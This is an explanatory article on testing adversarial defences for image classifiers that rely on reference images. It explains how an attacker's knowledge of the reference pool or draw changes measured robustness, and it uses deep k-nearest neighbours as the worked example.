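# Adversarial defences that use reference images: testing them when the attacker knows the references

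## How a classifier can use reference images as a defence

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often make it give the wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Some defences have the classifier use other pictures, called reference images, each time it labels a new one. These may come from the training set, a small trusted collection or a database of web photographs, and the defender may keep them secret or draw new ones for every prediction. Such a defence may make the classifier itself harder to fool, or it may only make the attacker's work harder while the references stay hidden, and the test results can look the same in both cases.

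### Adversarial examples and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered to make a network misclassify them. They treated the alteration as an optimisation problem: given an image x and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. They found such changes for every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered image as "ostrich".

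The attacker has to choose the change carefully, because random noise works poorly. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Optimised changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on a different set of images.

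Any test has to limit how much the attacker can change an image, since otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε, and is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each of the 3,072 colour values in an image may change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by the full 8 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 (with pixel values between 0 and 1), so budgets in different norms can't be compared directly.

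Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the attacker's budget allows. Testers can't check every change, so they run strong attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. In their study, one standard network's accuracy falls from 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0% under attack.

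### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in this field are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the standard test. It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label y. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise it, starting from a random point within the budget and repeating one update:

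xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the magnitude, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven steps in the same direction would change a value by 14 levels, but the projection limits the change to 8. Repeating the procedure from other random points guards against a poor start. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step predecessor of PGD.

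A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues hardened a network by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples that are generated afresh as training proceeds. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. They also ran seven-step PGD on a copy with ordinary training and tested the hardened network on the resulting images. Its accuracy on those was 86.0%, which on its own would suggest that the network was nearly immune.

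### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

A defence that uses reference images needs a way to measure how similar two images are. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because two photographs of the same dog, taken a step apart, may differ at almost every pixel. Defences therefore usually compare embeddings. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and an image's embedding is the list produced by a chosen layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes the lists from successive layers as increasingly abstract representations of the input, until at the end a simple linear rule can separate the classes. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that lie close together.

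The k-nearest-neighbour method uses this closeness to classify images. The defender stores the embeddings of many labelled images. For a new image, the system computes the embedding, finds the k closest stored embeddings and returns their most common label. With k = 1, it returns the label of the closest image, so the border between two references of different classes runs halfway between them.

One weakness of this defence is that the network computes the embedding from the attacked image. Papernot and McDaniel note that successive layers magnify small perturbations, so a change too small to see can move the embedding a long way, perhaps into the middle of the wrong class. An attacker can aim for that directly and ignore the network's final output.

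### Why clean references might help

The usual argument for references is geometric. Nearly all possible arrays of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy a tiny part of the space, which researchers picture as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) credits Tanay and Griffin, in 2016, with the conjecture that adversarial examples lie off this surface. The network sees no examples there during training, so its output can be more or less anything. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) puts the hypothesis in physical terms, saying that no physical process could have produced the adversarial image. The proposed defence is to move the image back to the surface before classifying it. Since nobody has a formula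 for the surface, a stock of clean images stands in for it.

There is some evidence that attacks work by moving images off the manifold of natural images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that the closest point on the manifold to an ordinary adversarial example is almost always the original test image. The perturbation had therefore left the manifold nearly at a right angle, and a perfect projection would have undone it. But the right angle alone does not establish that leaving the manifold makes the attack work, because almost any direction is close to perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold in a high-dimensional space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072. A random perturbation in that space would have less than 1% of its squared length along a flat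 20-dimensional surface.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) comes closer to identifying the cause. It splits an attack into a part along the manifold and a part away from it, and finds that most of the attack's effect came from the part away from the manifold, even though the perturbation looked meaningful to the eye. A further experiment added noise to the training images so that training covered the region containing perturbations of size 0.15. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, much as the hypothesis predicts.

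Not all adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, though. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses artificial points on spheres, so the manifold is known exactly. Its attack, a form of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, still found adversarial examples. Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, attribute these to gaps between the training examples and the classifier's erratic behaviour within those gaps.

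Earlier defences tried to project inputs back with a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, but they remained vulnerable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined one of them, Defense-GAN, on handwritten digits. Even assuming a perfect projection, it found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, at 1.46 times the distortion needed without the defence. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) describes this group of methods as still vulnerable despite their theoretical promise. Stored photographs have an advantage over a generator because every one of them is a real image. But they pull the decision back to the right class only if the search returns images of that class, and the attacker can move the embedding that the search depends on.

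### Four uses of references

A defence takes its references from a set of images called the reference pool. The references it uses for a particular prediction are called the reference draw. Defences use references to make a prediction in four ways.

Reference images can replace the input. The defence of Dubey and colleagues finds the input's nearest neighbours among as many as 50 billion web images and averages the classifier's predictions for those neighbours. References can also supply labels, as when Papernot and McDaniel find the closest training images at every layer of the network and use their labels to classify the input. A classifier can also use attention, in which learned similarity scores determine how much each reference's embedding contributes to the prediction. Zhao and Cho do this with retrieved neighbours, and *RobustQuote* (2025) does it with one randomly drawn image per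 class. Finally, references can be used to detect anomalies, by treating an input as suspect if its neighbours do not support the predicted label.

Tampering with the references themselves, known as poisoning, is a different threat and is not covered here. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates backdoors implanted during training from adversarial attacks on the finished model.

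### An example on a line

*RobustQuote* gives a second argument for using references, which has little to do with manifolds. Its defence draws new references for every prediction, so a perturbation that the attacker computed against one set may fail against the next. This protection depends on the attacker not knowing which references will be drawn. A one-dimensional toy example is enough to show how much this helps.

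Suppose that an embedding is one number and that the classifier returns the label of the nearest reference. An input at 0 is 3 away from a class-A reference at −3 and 5 away from a class-B reference at 5, so its label is A. The halfway point between the references is 1, so an attacker who knows both of them needs to shift the input by just over 1 towards B. At 1.01, the distances to A and B are 4.01 and 3.99, and the label changes to B.

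Now suppose the attacker knows where the A reference is, but knows only that the B reference lies between 4 and 6. The halfway point is then between 0.5 and 1.5, so a shift of just over 1.5 always suffices. At 1.51, the A reference is 4.51 away, while a B reference at 6, the worst case, is 4.49 away. The attacker's uncertainty increases the shift needed to guarantee success by half, but does not make the attack impossible.

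When B is 5, an attacker with a budget below 1 fails even if they know everything, so the defender could publish the references without losing that protection. If the budget is above 1.5, hiding the references achieves nothing. Between 1 and 1.5, an informed attacker is sure to succeed, while an uninformed one has to guess. The guess is easy on a line, because only one direction is worth trying and the attacker can push as far as the budget allows. But an image has thousands of directions, and an attacker who doesn't know where the references lie may use the budget on the wrong ones, so hiding the references can hinder a real attack more than the toy case suggests.

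The protection also shrinks as the attacker learns more. Suppose the attacker looks at similar images and learns that the B reference lies between 4.9 and 5.1. A shift of just over 1.05 is then always enough, and nearly all of the advantage from secrecy is gone, even though the attacker has never seen the reference itself.

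## Stating what the attacker knows and how it could be learned

The attacker at the end of the example on a line never saw the reference, yet overcame nearly all of the protection that secrecy gave. A robustness figure for a reference-based defence therefore means little unless the tester states what the attacker knew. Security researchers include this in the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here the attacker normally aims for any wrong label, and the perturbation budget sets the capabilities. Knowledge is harder to specify, because the defender can hide more parts of a reference-based system than of an ordinary classifier.

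Carlini and colleagues add that a defence without a threat model often makes claims that are either impossible or trivial to falsify. Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy without defining the attacker. Critics can always find an attacker who succeeds by knowing everything, but supporters can reply that nobody would know that much.

### Five levels of knowledge about the references

| Attacker | What the attacker has |
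|---|---|
| Oblivious | The base model, and no account of the defence |
| Method-aware | The algorithm (how the system picks references and what it does with them), but no reference data |
| Substitute-pool | The algorithm, and either part of the real pool or other images that stand in for it |
| Known-pool | The algorithm and the whole pool, but not the draw if the system samples its references |
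| Known-draw | The exact references that the system will use for the attacked prediction |

An oblivious attacker computes a perturbation against the base model and submits the perturbed image to the defended system. The attack may fail simply because it was aimed at a different model, which is why the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues looked nearly immune to images computed against another network. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence an absolute bare minimum that suggests nothing about further attacks. They report that Carlini and Wagner used this setting in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even there, and that the two now discourage others from citing that work to justify the setting.

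A method-aware attacker knows that the defence uses reference images but has none. Few real attackers would lack images for long, because the references are usually photographs of classes whose names the attacker knows, and photographs of a class such as dogs are easy to find. Testing at this level is still useful because it shows how much a defence gains when the attacker has no data.

The substitute-pool level covers a wide range, from an attacker who holds half of the real pool to one who has a few hundred pictures from a different camera. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know in image-classification research, distinguishes between the exact training data, fresh samples from the same distribution, and data of any other origin. The same distinctions work for references, and a tester should also state how many images the attacker had.

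An evaluation should state whether the attacker knows the network's weights separately from whether they know the references. A company might run a public network on a private collection of references, so the attacker has only the weights. Another might train a private network and take its references from a public dataset, so the attacker has only the references. Neither attacker is strictly stronger than the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum formalise this with a partial order, in which one attacker ranks above another only if they can obtain everything the other has, either directly or by an efficient computation. They apply this order within four categories of information (model, data, training and defence), and attackers who lead in different categories are not ranked against each other.

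Attackers can also use knowledge on one axis to make up for a lack of it on the other. In the attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed, information about the model had a disproportionate effect on success, but attackers who lacked it could make up most of the difference with information about the training data or the training process. A defender who hides the weights should therefore not assume that leaked references are harmless. To measure how much knowing the references helps an attacker, the tester has to hold the attacker's knowledge of the weights fixed and vary only knowledge of the references.

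*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker the model architecture, the training algorithm and the right to send queries, which suggests a minimum for both axes. If the reference mechanism counts as part of the architecture, as it reasonably should, an oblivious attacker has less than this minimum. The paper's list of things a defender might hide also separates the values of a system's random choices from their distribution. For reference images, this is the difference between knowing which images were drawn and knowing the pool they were drawn from.

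### When a known pool gives away the draw

Whether the two highest levels differ depends on how the system picks its references. Let c(x, R) be 1 if the system labels image x correctly with references R, and 0 otherwise. If the system samples R at random, a known-draw attacker can fit the change δ to the references, while a known-pool attacker has to settle on one δ before knowing which references will come up. Against the best possible attack of each kind, the expected accuracy on one image is:

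known draw: E_R [ min_δ c(x + δ, R) ]

known pool: min_δ E_R [ c(x + δ, R) ]

E_R is the average over the possible draws, and min_δ is the minimum over changes within the budget. The known-pool figure is never the lower of the two, because fitting a change to each draw is at least as effective as using a single change for all of them.

A system that retrieves the nearest references has no such randomness. Its references are a fixed function N of the submitted image, so anyone who has the pool and the embedding network can compute N(x + δ) for every candidate change δ. Both expressions then reduce to min_δ c(x + δ, N(x + δ)), so knowing the pool is equivalent to knowing the draw.

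In another example on a line, the input and a class-A reference are both at 0, class-B references are at −4 and 4, and the attacker can shift the input by up to 2.5. If the system retrieves the nearest reference from the whole pool, a shift to 2.1 always works, because the B reference at 4 is then 1.9 away and the A reference is 2.1 away. Suppose instead that the system uses the A reference and one B reference, picked by a coin toss. An attacker who knows the draw can move the input towards the B reference in use and always succeed. An attacker who knows only the pool has to guess the direction and succeeds half the time. Robust accuracy is therefore 50% when the attacker knows only the pool and 0% when the attacker also knows the draw.

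The equivalence for retrieval holds only if the attacker can compute exactly which neighbours the defence will retrieve. An attacker who has the pool but not the embedding network cannot do this. Large search systems may also use approximate methods that return slightly different neighbours on different runs, and a defender may add images to the pool after the attacker has copied it. In each case the attacker still has some uncertainty about the draw, and the tester should state its source.

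| Defence | References | How the system picks them | Known pool and known draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and McDaniel | Training images | Nearest neighbours at every layer | Same |
| Zhao and Cho | Retrieved images | Nearest neighbours | Same |
| Dubey and colleagues | Up to 50 billion web images | Nearest neighbours | Same, if the search is repeatable |
| *RobustQuote* | One image per class | At random for each prediction | Different |

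### Splitting the gain in two

With the levels in place, a tester can divide the improvement that a defence reports. Three measurements are enough, all with the same test images, the same budget and the same knowledge of the weights. A_base is the robust accuracy of the base model under a direct attack. A_draw is that of the defended model against a known-draw attacker, and A_hidden is that of the defended model against an attacker who lacks the references. Then:

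A_hidden − A_base = (A_draw − A_base) + (A_hidden − A_draw)

The left side is the total gain, which is usually what a paper reports. On the right, A_draw − A_base is the gain that remains when the attacker has full knowledge, and A_hidden − A_draw is the gain that depends on the attacker lacking that knowledge.

As an invented example, suppose accuracy under attack is 40% for the base model, 46% for the defended model when the attacker knows which references were drawn, and 62% when the attacker has no reference data. The defence gains 22 points in total, but only 6 remain when the attacker knows the draw. The other 16 depend on keeping the references secret. If the 46% were instead 36%, the defence would lose 4 points against the informed attacker, and secrecy would account for a 26-point gain. The references would then have given the informed attacker a new way to attack the model.

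The two gains support different claims. With a surviving gain of 6 points, the defender can publish the references and still claim that they make the classifier harder to fool at this budget. The defender can also compare the result with that of any other defence whose attacker knew everything. A gain that depends on the attacker's ignorance supports a claim about a particular deployment, where somebody keeps the references secret and has a plan in case they leak. This gain is worth having if the secret is easy to keep, but it isn't evidence that the classifier itself is harder to fool, and a leak could quickly erase all of it even if the weights stay the same.

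A tester who measures the intermediate levels can split the ignorance term further. Suppose the defended model scores 62% against a method-aware attacker, 53% against one with a substitute pool, 49% against one who knows the pool and 46% against one who knows the draw. The 16 points then divide into 9 for denying the attacker any data, 4 for hiding the exact pool and 3 for hiding the draw. In this example, keeping the pool secret protects at most 7 points, because an attacker can remove the other 9 by collecting similar photographs.

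Oblivious attacks don't belong in this calculation. An oblivious attacker doesn't know the references or the method, and may not know there is a defence. If A_hidden comes from such an attack, the "ignorance" term also includes everything the attacker would have gained by reading the paper.

Weak attacks distort the split as well. Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the difference between two of them can be too high or too low. A weak known-draw attack leaves A_draw too high, which favours the defence by inflating the surviving gain and shrinking the part that depends on ignorance. Comparing accuracy under the two attacks gives a partial check. An attacker who knows the draw can ignore it and run the less informed attack, so accuracy should be no higher against the known-draw attacker than against the less informed one. If it is higher by more than sampling noise, the known-draw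 attack was too weak.

### Why "white-box" does not settle the matter

Most papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines all three terms in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings the developer chose). This category includes adaptive attacks, where the attacker knows about the defence. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and may be able to query the system. Grey-box covers the range between the two.

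Taken literally, "full knowledge" would include the references and the draw, but NIST lists only items that are fixed before the first prediction. The list does not mention images used after that point or the system's random choices. The white-box definition explicitly includes training data, so it covers the pool if a defence uses its own training set. It is unclear whether the definition also covers a separate private collection or references drawn afresh each time.

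"Grey-box" is even vaguer, because it covers attackers who would probably get very different results against a nearest-neighbour defence. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who knows the weights but not the training data. NIST also describes a common assumption that the attacker knows the feature representation and has data distributed like the training data. For a defence that uses reference images, this corresponds to a substitute-pool attacker who has the embedding network.

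Researchers also disagree about what white-box means. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), a white-box attacker knows every parameter, including those of the defence. The paper adds a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the whole training process and can use it to train substitute models. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also claims a white-box evaluation, but withholds a secret key that the system uses to transform each image before classifying it. The two papers' white-box results are therefore not directly comparable.

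#### An attacker with the weights and no idea of the defence

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two axes can be. It presents a defence for CLIP, a network that places images and written descriptions in one embedding space and labels an image by the closest description. The defence adds weak and then strong random noise to the incoming image and compares how far the embedding moves each time. It uses this comparison to set how strongly to push the embedding towards, and past, the average embedding of several noisy copies. It uses no reference images, so it matters here only for its threat model.

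Malik and colleagues state that threat model unusually clearly. Their attacker is "white-box with respect to the frozen encoder" but "oblivious to the test-time defense". The attacker has the weights and gradients of both CLIP encoders, the class names and the text templates. The attacker does not know that there is a defence, let alone its noise levels, the number of noisy copies, the strength of the correction or the threshold that triggers it. According to the paper, six earlier defences for CLIP follow the same convention. The convention is meant to represent attackers who download the public model and don't know what a user has added to it.

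Against this attacker, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, undefended CLIP gets 0.03% of attacked images right on average over twelve datasets, and the defended version gets 59.92%. Malik and colleagues also tried PGD with 100 steps, an attack with a different loss, and AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks, but they aimed all of these at undefended CLIP. A better optimiser makes the attack on undefended CLIP more thorough, but the attacker is still oblivious to the defence. The gain of almost 60 points therefore applies to an oblivious attacker, and finding out how much of it depends on the attacker's ignorance would require an attack on the defended system.

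Even the published figures suggest that a little knowledge would help an attacker. Accuracy is 58.47% at a budget of 1/255 and rises to 61.04% at 4/255, because the system is worse at distinguishing weakly attacked images from clean ones. Any change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger, so an attacker with a budget of 4/255 who had only read the paper could use the weaker attack and reduce accuracy to 58.47%.

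The paper's appendix shows a second oddity of oblivious testing, in two earlier defences that correct embeddings in a similar way. When testers attack every image, including those that CLIP already gets wrong, accuracy under attack can reach 85.3% at some settings, higher than undefended CLIP's 66.5% on clean images. The attack always pushes the embedding away from the true class. The defence pushes it back and can overshoot, so an image that CLIP originally misclassified may end up classified correctly. An informed attacker would leave such an image alone, since it was already misclassified. Malik and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only the images that CLIP classifies correctly before the attack.

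#### A white-box attacker who lacks one of the networks

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses the labels in another way. Its defence, ZePAD, combines three networks that compute embeddings. The defender hardens two public models by training them on adversarial examples, and trains the third network on local, clean data. ZePAD weights each network's vote by that network's confidence. It doesn't use reference images either.

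The "semi-black-box" attacker knows the training method and dataset of the public network under attack. The "white-box" attacker also has the second public network. Lei and colleagues do not list the locally trained network for either attacker, so "white-box" here means access to the public parts of the system, with a third of the vote still private. They consider even this pessimistic, because an attacker could hardly guess which two public networks a defender had chosen.

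An attacker who knows more should never do worse, but in these experiments the white-box attacker often seems to. With networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and the same type of attack, average robust accuracy on a dataset of house numbers was 86.97% against the semi-black-box attacker and 89.10% against the white-box one. Accuracy was higher against the white-box attacker on four of the six datasets. The averages cover different combinations of networks, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, they give no evidence that the white-box attacker made good use of the extra information, and the difference between them can't be used to measure how much keeping the second network secret helps the defence.

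A tester can avoid these problems by dropping the labels, or by keeping them and also stating which of the five levels describes the attacker's knowledge of the references and which weights the attacker has. For example, "white-box, known pool, unknown draw" is short and leaves little ambiguity.

### How secret references become known

A defender who relies on the extra robustness gained when the attacker doesn't know the references needs some reason to think the attacker won't learn them. There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly a reference pool leaks, so most of what follows is reasoning from how these systems work.

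An attacker can learn the pool of references most easily when it is public, because no leak is needed. Many experimental defences take their references from the training set of a public benchmark, which anyone can download. If the system also retrieves from this pool deterministically, an attacker who has the embedding network can work out which references it will select.

Some systems explain a label by showing users the stored images that most resemble their input, which gives an attacker references directly. An attacker who wants to fool the system on one picture can submit it to see its nearest references, without copying the whole pool, which might take a great many queries. The nearest references may change as the perturbation grows, but the attacker can submit the altered picture to see the new ones.

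Even when the neighbours are hidden, an attacker can still learn about where the references are from the labels. In the earlier example on a line, the attacker knows the A reference and knows that the border between the classes lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The attacker submits an input at 1.0 and reads the label. If the label is B, the border is below 1.0, and if it is A, the border is above. Each further query halves the remaining interval, so after ten queries the attacker knows the border to within 0.001. Because the border lies halfway between the references, the attacker also knows where the B reference is to within 0.002.

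Images are much harder than points on a line because the embedding has many dimensions, the attacker controls pixels rather than embeddings, and one border may involve many references. But the attacker needs less information than the example gives, because finding the border is enough to fool the classifier, even if it doesn't reveal the reference behind it. If the references are drawn at random, the border moves from one query to the next. By querying many times, the attacker can learn how the borders are distributed, which helps them learn about the pool but doesn't reveal the next draw.

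Other attacks are designed to recover data. NIST defines membership inference as working out whether a particular record was in the training set, and data reconstruction as working out the content or features of training data. An attacker may be able to do both through queries alone. When the reference pool is the training set, these attacks apply unchanged. When the pool is separate, the attacker could submit a candidate photograph and look for unusual confidence, since an image in the pool has a reference at distance zero. This would need to be tested on a real defence, and whether it works would depend on how much of its output the system reveals.

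The remaining route is theft, by an employee with access to the files or by an intruder. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), which concerns text, includes this risk in its case for assuming that attackers know a detector in full, because its code is often public and, if not, they could obtain the details by inference or by breaking into the network. The paper asserts this without measuring it. The argument is somewhat stronger for reference images, because a working system needs access to its pool, or at least the embeddings, for every prediction. A pool that several servers share is also harder to guard than one short password.

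### Can a reference pool count as a key?

Kerckhoffs's principle (1883), a standard in cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to adversarial examples and conclude that a defender can't reasonably expect to keep the algorithm secret, even in a black-box setting. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that relying on secrecy puts the robustness of the entire system at risk once somebody uncovers the hidden part.

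Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on secrets, as cryptography depends on a secret key even when the cipher is public, but they ask the defender to justify each one. Generally, the defender should be able to generate a new secret efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who sends queries should learn nothing about the secret. In their example of a secret that fails, a defender adds the same random vector to every output of the network, and the attacker finds the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

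*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* tries to meet this standard for images. The algorithm is public, and a short key determines how the system transforms its input. But replacing a leaked key means retraining the model, which is slow. The threat model also assumes that the attacker never sees output produced with the correct key. This excludes attempts to extract the key by querying the system, which a defence must withstand to meet the standard.

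A reference pool drawn from a public training set was never secret. If the pool is private and the system only looks up neighbours, the defender can replace the stored images and recompute their embeddings without changing the network. This still requires new labelled images, and a classifier trained to work with particular references may need retraining.

The larger difficulty is that the new pool resembles the old one. A stolen cryptographic key is useless after a change because the new key is unrelated to it, but two sets of dog photographs from the same source have much in common. After the swap, the thief no longer has a known pool but still has a substitute pool, and may keep most of the advantage. The attacker at the end of the first example on a line was in a similar position, knowing roughly where the B reference lay and needing only a slightly larger shift.

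A private pool also looks weak against extraction. Its references are there to affect the labels, so every answer gives a persistent attacker some information about the references. A defender could limit the number of queries or return labels without confidence scores. These measures slow the attacker down, but testers would need to measure whether they do so enough for each system.

There is a much better case for keeping references secret when the system draws them at random for each prediction. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness that the system chooses at prediction time, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. For references, that means giving the attacker the pool and the sampling rule but not the draw. Past draws reveal nothing about future ones if the sampling is independent. Testing a sampled defence against a known-pool attacker is therefore fair, and the robustness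 gained by hiding the draw can be legitimate.

Even so, a draw is a weaker secret than a cryptographic key. With ten classes, 100 candidate images in each and one reference per class, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible draws, so nobody will guess the right one. However, a perturbation computed for one draw may work for thousands of similar ones, whereas a key with one wrong digit doesn't work at all. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. In the coin toss between −4 and 4, an attacker who wins half the time and can submit the same image three times, with a new draw each time, succeeds at least once in 87.5% of cases.

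The defender also has to make sure the draw is unpredictable. The system must choose its references after the attacker has committed to an image, using a random number generator whose state the attacker can't reconstruct. NIST counts control of the source code among the attacker's possible capabilities and gives the random number generator as an example of what such an attacker might modify. If a defence reuses one seed for every prediction, perhaps to make its experiments repeatable, the draw is fixed, and an attacker who knows the pool, the sampling rule and the seed can compute it.

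## Testing nearest-neighbour voting when the references are known

Nearest-neighbour voting does not choose its references at random, so an attacker who has the reference pool and the network has everything that determines the label. This makes it the easiest reference-based defence to test against an attacker with full knowledge. Even so, the early tests made the defence look far stronger than it was, because the attackers had the references but used them badly.

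### How deep k-nearest neighbours labels an image

The best-studied defence of this kind is deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018. It keeps a trained network as it is and replaces only the final decision. For a new image x, the system finds the k nearest training images at every layer, using the angle between embeddings as the distance, and collects their labels. For each candidate label j, it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

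α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

Whether a given count is high depends on what is normal for clean images. The defender therefore sets aside a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training, and computes the same count for each of them, using its true label. The score of label j is

p_j(x) = share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j)

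The system returns the label with the highest score, and Papernot and McDaniel call that score the credibility of the prediction. Suppose the network has four layers and k is 75, so there are 300 neighbours, and 270 are sixes and 30 are fives. The count against "six" is 30. If 450 of 750 calibration images had at least 30 neighbours with a different label from their own, the score for "six" is 0.6. The count against "five" is 270, and if only 3 calibration images had a count that high, its score is 0.004. The system returns "six" with a credibility of 0.6.

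DkNN is almost as accurate on ordinary images as the network alone. On MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Papernot and McDaniel measured 99.1% for DkNN and 99.2% for the network. They argue that DkNN is robust because it takes votes at every layer, including the early ones. Successive layers magnify a small perturbation, so it may dominate the last layer while hardly affecting the first. They therefore expected that an attacker would have to move the early embeddings as well, and that this would take a perturbation large enough to alter what the image shows.

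### The first attacks on DkNN

Papernot and McDaniel first attacked the network alone and passed the resulting images to DkNN (the oblivious setting). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7% and DkNN's to 16.8%. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, also reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7%, but DkNN still classified 94.4% of those images correctly.

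The 94.4% is probably due more to the attack than to the defence. If an image is only just past the network's decision boundary, a slightly different classifier can easily classify it correctly. For attacks transferred from another model, Carlini and colleagues recommend making images that the source model misclassifies with high confidence. They suggest using the undefended baseline as the source, because the attacker can optimise against it reliably.

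Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack for DkNN itself, and gave the attacker the training set so that the result would not depend on obscurity. The attacker picks a guide image g, the image of another class whose first-layer embedding f₁(g) is closest to that of x, and makes x imitate it:

minimise ‖f₁(x + δ) − f₁(g)‖ over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This attack fooled DkNN on 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3. Many of the altered digits looked ambiguous to a person, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that an attacker has to change the content of the image.

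The result can't be a valid measure of robustness, because an attacker with no knowledge of DkNN had already reduced its accuracy to 16.8% with a smaller budget. The same thing happened on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The guide-image attack succeeded on 70.0% of images at a budget of 0.1, while BIM on the bare network reduced DkNN's accuracy to 17.9% at half that budget. In both cases, knowing the references appeared to make the attacker weaker, so the informed attack was a poor one. It tried to match one particular image when any majority of wrong-class neighbours would have been enough, and it did this at the first layer, where the embedding still follows the pixels closely.

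### Why a vote gives no useful gradient

Running PGD directly on DkNN fails whether or not DkNN is robust, because the label changes only in jumps. In the first example on a line, the A reference was at −3, the B reference at 5 and the border at 1. Moving the input from 0 to 0.5 changes neither the nearest reference nor the label. The label's derivative is zero everywhere except at the border, where it doesn't exist. PGD steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is zero here, so the attack never leaves its starting point, even though a shift of 1.01 would change the label.

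This is gradient masking, where a model appears robust because its gradients are uninformative, although adversarial examples exist nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote, uses the nearest-neighbour classifier as its example and notes that such models often remain vulnerable to adversarial examples that work on a smooth version of the same model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* turns this into a general technique, in which the attacker runs the defence unchanged but uses a differentiable approximation of the step that lacks useful gradients when computing them.

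In DkNN, only the search and the count are discrete. The embeddings change smoothly with the pixels, and so do their distances to the references. On the line, moving from 0 to 0.5 shortens the distance to B from 5 to 4.5, so the attacker can see which way to move long before the label changes. Knowing the pool helps because the attacker needs the reference, or something close to it, to compute that distance.

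### Replacing the vote with a smooth function

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built an attack on this idea. Their attacker has the training set, the network's weights, k, the distance measure and the calibration set, so in the terms used here, the attacker knows the pool and therefore the draw. They argue that the training set is in some sense equivalent to the weights of an ordinary model, since a nearest-neighbour classifier has no other parameters. By that reasoning, a test that hides the references from the attacker is no more white-box than one that hides the weights.

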